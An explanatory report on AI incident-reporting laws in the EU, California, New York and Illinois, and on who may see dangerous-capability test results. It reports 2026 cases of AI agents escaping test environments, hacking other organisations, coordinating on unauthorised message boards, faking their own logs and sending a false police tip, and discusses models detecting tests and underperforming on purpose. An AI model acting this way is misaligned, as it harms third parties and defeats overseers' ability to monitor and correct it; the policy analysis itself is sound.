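Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider reports an incident to the market surveillance authority (the regulator that enforces product rules) in the country where it happened, and that country's authorities notify the Commission. A company that only uses the system tells the provider first and then the regulator.

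The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The refund case almost certainly falls outside Article 73, because a refund agent isn't on the high-risk list and €40,000 is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. But if another firm used the same model to screen job applicants, and the system rejected people because of their ethnicity, the provider would have to report it once the Act's high-risk rules apply. That would be true even if only one employer used the system and nobody was physically hurt.

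Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause without first telling the authorities.

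Article 55 sets no deadlines in days, so the Code does. Its limits are the same as Article 73's for deaths, disruption of infrastructure and most other harms, and it adds a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should cover most of what an engineer would want: the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause, the response and any related pattern of near misses.

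The five-day category doesn't match the Act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention cybersecurity. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. A developer whose breach caused none of the harms listed in the Act could therefore argue that it had no duty to report it, and this dispute has already come up.

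### Who may pass an EU report on

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to keep information confidential, including the Commission, national regulators and the outside bodies that certify systems. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. They may request only information that is strictly necessary to assess a risk, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

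Deleting data limits what a thief could steal from a regulator. It also weakens a long-term record of failures, because a detail that looks irrelevant to one incident may explain another years later.

European authorities can issue warnings, and they can share confidential information with each other and with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to confidentiality terms. The Act doesn't require anyone to pass the lessons of an incident to other developers or to publish a summary of the reports. People can still request documents under the EU's general rules on public access, which, unlike the American state laws, make no special exception for AI incident reports. But the Commission would probably refuse most such requests, because those rules let it withhold documents to protect commercial interests and investigations.

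### The register of high-risk systems

The Act as adopted also creates a register of high-risk systems, and anyone can search most of it. Each entry gives the provider, the system's name and purpose, the countries where it is available, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. Incident reports don't go into the register, so a reader could learn that a company had recalled its hiring software but not which incident led to the recall.

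Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries contain fewer fields and omit the instructions for use. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead. The secure section keeps criminals from studying police tools, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from finding out which systems the police or border guards use, even though the people affected can rarely avoid them. The register could have shown the public each system's purpose and provider and hidden only operational details.

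### California's SB 53

California's law covers fewer developers and much rarer events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

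- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

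A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident where a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Information that a model provides doesn't count if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere, a rule that puts Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession into law.

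These thresholds are so high that a developer would have no duty to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. A separate part of SB 53, which protects employees who raise concerns, defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include theft of weights that leads to property damage. That definition determines which employees are protected, but not what the company must report.

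Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover", so a company that investigates slowly might claim that the 15 days haven't started. Mondaq also found that, when the law was new, the office had not yet released its official reporting system and offered only contact details.

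A report needs only four items: the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office has to review only those from developers. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, also send the office a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries.

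All of these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This might be true of a detailed technical account, but the required form has no field for causes, fixes or steps to reproduce. Exempting the whole record hides much that would not help an attacker. A better reason for the exemption is probably that it encourages candid reports.

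The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The list does not include other developers, so a competitor whose model has the same weakness would have to learn about it some other way.

### Redactions and the annual summary

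Companies also control some of what the public sees. SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but lets them remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

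From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report may not include anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. It may contain little, because Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met the reporting threshold. If a few incidents do qualify, the office will have to choose between a vague summary and a detailed one that may reveal which companies were involved, because the industry is so small that removing names hides little.

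### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but the legislature repealed and replaced that version, so descriptions of the law from 2025 are out of date. The final version became law in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

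| Rule | What must be reported | Who receives it | Deadline | Who else may receive it | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Other European authorities | No summary required |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | The Commission and other European authorities | No summary required |
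| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Other government bodies | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
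| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | Anonymised annual summary by 2029; redacted audits |

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This leaves less room for delay than California's rule, under which the period begins when developers "discover" an incident. A developer can correct an early report later.

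The RAISE Act's sponsor claimed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that the act "expands access to critical safety incident reports". The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the statute's reporting section, supports this claim only for officials. New York's office can share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may weigh the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas California must. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, even after the office shares them.

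All three states may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard. A developer that did so in New York would have to send the state a copy of each federal report. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California could stop receiving reports of incidents that developers now report to it directly. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) also lets New York's office add reporting rules, including rules for information gathered after an incident.

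Illinois has the most unusual access rule. From 2028, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

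Illinois's audit provisions also entitle state officials only to the redacted copy, although the state exempts unredacted audits from public-records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to hold some. A private auditor whom the developer chooses and pays therefore sees more than the regulator does. This keeps sensitive details out of a government database that someone might break into, but the regulator must depend on the auditor's judgement about anything the developer redacts.

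The maximum fines also differ. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, as set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, and a late draft of the Illinois bill had the same amounts. The fines for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but they can't be fined under these provisions for failing to do so.

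### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on the weaknesses of these regimes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of that year's agent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that had been hacked and the developers' own announcements. Mandatory reports didn't bring them to light. Kara argues that California's threshold is too high, and that the EU requires neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

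1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting.
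7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Existing law only partly covers internal incidents and the preservation of evidence. The state forms have a field for internal use of a model, but no one has to fill in the form unless the incident meets the threshold for harm or catastrophic risk. Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars providers from tampering with evidence. The five-year retention rule in the state laws covers redacted documents but not the logs an investigator would need.

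Under two of the recommendations, independent investigators would need nearly the whole incident record, including the logs, and other developers would need at least the cause and the fix. Current laws don't require regulators to share anything with either group.

California may soon go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, including wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wants to cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These were still proposals to a legislature due back on 7 December, as Wiblin,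 who was campaigning for them, acknowledged in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

### The case against broader mandates

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, thinks sweeping mandates would burden companies that build or use AI. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he warned that such rules could collect unnecessary information, produce little of use and expose companies to lawsuits. He preferred a narrow focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities.

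Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replied that a well-designed system would lower the legal risk, because a company could show a court that it had learned from reported failures and acted on them. But a company that ignored the warnings would have created a written record of doing so, which could raise its legal risk.

Neither gave any figures for the cost. If near misses outnumber harmful events by anything like the 300 to one that Wei and Heim cite, a law that made every near miss reportable could send a small office more reports than it could handle. The problem would be worst under the AI Act, which covers many more companies than the state laws. Jeanmarie's own proposal avoids much of this problem by making reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction,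 and leaving reports of near misses voluntary.

Sending reports of the same incident to several governments also increases the risk of a leak. If an incident met every definition, a frontier developer would have to notify five offices under different deadlines: California's emergency office, New York's new office, two offices in Illinois and the EU's AI Office. A report could leak from any of them. The short American forms would be of very little use to a thief, but a full report under the EU's Code, which includes the chain of events and the root cause, could be quite useful.

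Thierer's objection is stronger against a mandate that covers every company and every small malfunction than against GovAI's proposal, which is aimed at the few companies that train frontier models. The state laws are already about as narrow as he could want, and they don't require companies to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody gets hurt. A legislature could fix that by adding a few reportable events, such as any theft of weights or any escape from a test environment into another organisation's systems, without requiring reports of minor malfunctions such as a blocked refund.

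## Who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from several AI developers left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. For most of these incidents, the reporting laws either did not apply or their application was disputed, so who found out, and when, depended mainly on what the developer noticed and chose to disclose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

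In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start to 9 July, while OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. A California State Assembly committee paper notes that the intrusion went on for several days and reached accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face detected it.

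Hugging Face, the victim, announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a preliminary account on 21 July. European Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them before it told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Given those dates, the Commission can't have had much more than a day's notice before the account was published.

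More details came out over the following five weeks. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff revealed that the agents had worked together through message boards (Fortune, 2026). Either OpenAI hadn't known this in July or it had decided not to publish it yet. On 18 August the company described the changes it had made, including tighter containment and slower training of some models.

OpenAI also let the testing non-profit METR investigate independently. METR's report, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed some 17,600 actions. Its records are especially valuable because an agent would have had a harder time falsifying another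 company's logs.

After its investigation, METR thought the agents behind the attack mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, whereas early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers. A developer that relied on the early accounts might have moved its answer keys somewhere safer without fixing the underlying problem.

OpenAI's first account named one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. It said that more than one model had taken part but didn't give the total. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a Bloomberg count of three.

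### Other incidents and their delays

Three other incidents had different disclosure histories. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party learned | When the public learned |
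|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 84 days before OpenAI told Australia | About a month before OpenAI told Australia | When OpenAI emailed the government | By 23 September |
| Gemini tests | May | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October | By 9 October |

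The figure of 84 days between the breach and OpenAI telling Australia comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia after discovering the breach, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings until it had finished its internal investigation. But if both figures are right, nearly two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach.

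Google confirmed the Gemini incident on 18 September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. TechRadar puts the delay at roughly four months. TechRadar may be counting from the breach in May, and Fischer and Presta from when Google learned of it.

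*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Almost all of it passed before Anthropic detected the tip. A law requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened that delay by about a week at most, but it would have shortened the delay in the Medicare case by a month.

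Outside researchers documented another episode, which began before the Hugging Face attack. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a collaborative German website as their own notice board. Four cybersecurity specialists counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents and published their findings, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). They could presumably do this because the agents left the evidence on a site that outsiders could read. The Commission confirmed in September that it had an incident report from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the episode before or after the researchers exposed it.

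### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused none of these.

It is less clear whether the attack fits the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks it may have met some parts of the definition but doubts that it met all of them. Faked logs look like deception, and OpenAI could find it hard to claim the reporting exemption for tests designed to elicit deception, because it was testing the agents' hacking skills. The harder condition to meet is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk,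 which a break-in at one company might not do.

Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR published its findings. The state may have had private information, but the public evidence most relevant to the fourth category didn't yet exist. Any threshold that depends on causes has this weakness, because a developer has to decide whether an event is reportable before anyone has investigated it thoroughly. Under SB 53, the state also has no right to a report that would help it check the developer's decision.

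*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the governor's veto of his earlier, broader bill. OpenAI also asked for a stronger law, proposing that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Monitoring might have shortened the delays in Philadelphia and Australia, but it wouldn't by itself entitle the state to learn what developers found.

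### The EU investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily sent reports to the European Commission, but its AI Office judged the information insufficient and in October asked both companies for more. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed an investigation after consulting the Commission's panel of scientific experts. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

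Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request for information comes before formal proceedings. The request must set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model. Each company had received two requests and had replied by 24 November.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found either company in breach of the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

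The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers the 2026 incidents. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that its rules don't cover the testing phase. Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower case against the companies, that they had failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. This wouldn't require proving that the attack itself was a reportable serious incident, which is also disputed.

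Even if the Commission wins, the AI Office will have limited capacity to study what it receives. It has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few.

### The federal response of October 2026

In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications through a live US government website. The company had told the State Department directly, but its public report didn't name the systems involved. A department official said there had been one application in May and 19 in August, and that staff had processed none of them.

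The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The task force called disclosure a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying press reports, noted that nobody had specified how the government would check compliance or punish companies that did not disclose incidents. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

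The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their two main definitions:

- A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or keep it under human oversight.
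- A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications both seem to qualify, although neither clearly met California's threshold. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The refund case therefore probably doesn't qualify, because a customer talked the agent into paying out the €40,000. If the agent had ignored its spending limit on its own, the same loss could have been a control incident. Michael's process may be broader, since the task force is also concerned with jailbreaks.

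The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes voluntary practices for developers. Developers would keep logs that agents can't alter, preserve the model and its test environment for investigators, and analyse the root cause. They would also meet any legal duties they have, share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and give the public details "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. This amounts to two tiers of access, and the developer decides what goes into each.

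Victims have no clear place in this arrangement. The TechRadar author points out that the practices are written for companies that train and test agents, but none of the organisations the agents reached was doing either at the time. He advises possible victims to store their own logs where agents can't reach them, and to keep them long enough to investigate incidents that surface months later. His company sells security services, but the delays in Australia and Philadelphia support his advice.

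Developers also still have the usual fear of lawsuits under these practices. Hoefer notes that a candid report sets out root causes and what engineers knew, which could help someone sue the developer.

### What other developers could learn

The best evidence that publication helped another developer comes from Anthropic. Apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It announced them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first account. Anthropic didn't need OpenAI's logs or the details of the attack, only the knowledge that such an event was possible and roughly what to look for. Bostrom would call the same knowledge an idea hazard if it reached an attacker.

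Other developers could also learn from the public accounts that agents may coordinate without permission and falsify their records, and that a mistake in setting up a test can connect it to the real internet. They could then check their own test environments for these problems. But they couldn't obtain the unreleased prototype to repeat OpenAI's investigation, and they would need the original logs to judge whether METR's explanation of the agents' motives also fitted their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they may have shared more information in private. Developers outside the Forum had to rely on the public accounts.

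Outsiders also couldn't tell how common these incidents were. The TechRadar author counted roughly 30 incident accounts that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimated from lab reports and other documented cases that the true number was probably over 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their totals, but their answers are confidential, so a rival that finds five such incidents in its logs still can't tell whether that number is high.

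## Tests of dangerous capabilities and who may see them

An incident record exists because something went wrong, whereas developers produce capability findings on purpose, by testing their models. A dangerous-capability test is a set of questions or tasks that measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Its record has four layers, and a keeper can release each one separately:

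| Layer | What a reader gains | Typical readers |
|---|---|---|
| That the test exists | An idea of what the developer is worried about | Everyone |
| The score | A rough ranking of models by ability | Usually everyone |
| The questions | The chance to check the test, or to train a model on it | The test's maker, developers and chosen evaluators |
| The model's answers | Possibly usable instructions | The developer and the evaluator |

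Publishing the name of a test gives away very little. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests by name. A score gives away a little more, because it could help an attacker choose a model.

A model's answers can be the most dangerous part of a test, even when the model appears to refuse. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models for developers, found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a dual-use task and then named suitable tools. SecureBio published one of these replies but replaced the aim of the task and the correct answers with descriptions in brackets, so readers can see how the refusal failed without learning anything they could use.

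### A public test and a restricted one

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a test of hazardous knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark* because developers kept their own tests private, which stopped outside researchers from working on the problem. The first version of the test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

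The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous information, lies close to it or forms one part of it, but they leave out that information itself. The theory is that a model without this knowledge probably can't help with a weapon. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have all the parts of this knowledge and still be unable to combine them.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the test against US export controls. The team also held back 122 sensitive biology questions and tested two models on both these and the public ones. The models scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones, but results from only two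 fairly small models are weak evidence.

Publication let anyone work on unlearning, or removing knowledge from a trained model. Li and colleagues' method cut one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. In a smaller model, the method also removed much of the knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which legitimate users would miss.

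SecureBio took the opposite approach with its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments. The questions cover dual-use methods but leave out overtly hazardous material. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. Reflection AI, which isn't a Forum member, also gives results for the text-only questions in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so developers evidently don't have to be members to get a model scored.

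| | WMDP | VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,157 questions | 322 questions, some with images |
| Format | One correct answer out of four | Select every correct answer |
| Who can read the questions | Anyone | SecureBio and selected parties |
| Point of comparison | Guessing, 25% | Expert virologists, about 22% |
| Model scores | 65.5% and 76.3% on biology, for two open models in 2024 | 52% to about 61%, for OpenAI's flagship models in 2026 |

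According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the experts had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities. Models overtook them some time ago and are still improving. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, and its successor scored about 54% in June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. That is three points above GPT-6 Astra and nearly three times the expert baseline.

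Anyone who misses even one correct option gets the question wrong, which partly explains the experts' low scores. SecureBio also excludes questions that a model refuses to answer, so the score measures what the model knows and overstates how much help ordinary users get.

Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes because access to them is restricted. SecureBio has since written a second version that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too. Shortcuts therefore probably don't explain its result, but the public has to trust SecureBio on this. Anyone can inspect WMDP's questions, but its biology part may now be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, since an open model answered three-quarters of it correctly in 2024.

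### What system cards leave out

Most of what the public learns about these tests comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Developers tend to share verdicts and scores freely but are much more careful about what else they disclose.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its summary that the company treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It attributes the judgment about novel weapons partly to weaknesses that limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by the risk level they help to assess, with a separate group for information only, so readers can at least see which tests affected the verdict.

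Cybersecurity results can be more specific. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular also used GPT-6.2 Astra to find previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but the public got only a general description of them. Irregular says in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it leaves out technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in running systems.

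The reason for withholding details of software flaws no longer applies once the companies fix the flaws and users install the updates. Biological viruses have no comparable fix, so an evaluator may have to withhold a model's answer to a dangerous biology question indefinitely.

Naming a test but withholding its score is harder to justify. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google had done this repeatedly for Gemini 3 Pro and that Anthropic had done it several times in a 150-page card. Readers can't tell whether the missing result was alarming or reassuring, and a single percentage would help an attacker very little.

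Even a published score can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. The share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A system card records how the safeguards worked at launch, so someone who relied on it months later could think they were much stricter or looser than they are. SecureBio now posts the later scores on a public dashboard.

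### What outside evaluators can conclude

Government evaluators see much more than a system card contains. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their safety filters. The agencies also received details of how the safeguards work, their known weaknesses and the filters' scores for particular inputs. The public sees some of the agencies' conclusions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on AISI's tests of the model's behaviour.

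Testers who get more access before release may still be unable to evaluate the released product. AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. The government therefore knew more than the public about the original weakness but had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

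Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training; basic information about training and safeguards | Whether there are obvious dangers |
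| AL2 | Also the ability to train the model further, the probabilities behind its words, and a description of the developer's own test methods | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal workings, and full reports and transcripts of the developer's tests | The most accurate estimate, with a better chance of finding hidden abilities |

When a model does badly on a test of dangerous biology, an evaluator who sees only the public product can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, refused to use it or had its answer blocked by a filter. Testing a version without refusals, available at AL1, largely answers this question. The model may still have abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, so at AL2 the evaluator can train it on relevant examples and test it again. It may also be underperforming deliberately, and examining its internal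 workings at AL3 might reveal this.

Deliberate underperformance on these tests has become a more pressing worry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test might behave differently in it, and its answers alone may not show this.

Missing information also weakens a conclusion. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. METR couldn't tell from this whether both had missed the same thing. Full transcripts could have helped METR find out, though transcripts of biology tests may contain hazardous material. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting whatever isn't essential and giving the most sensitive reports only to evaluators with strong security.

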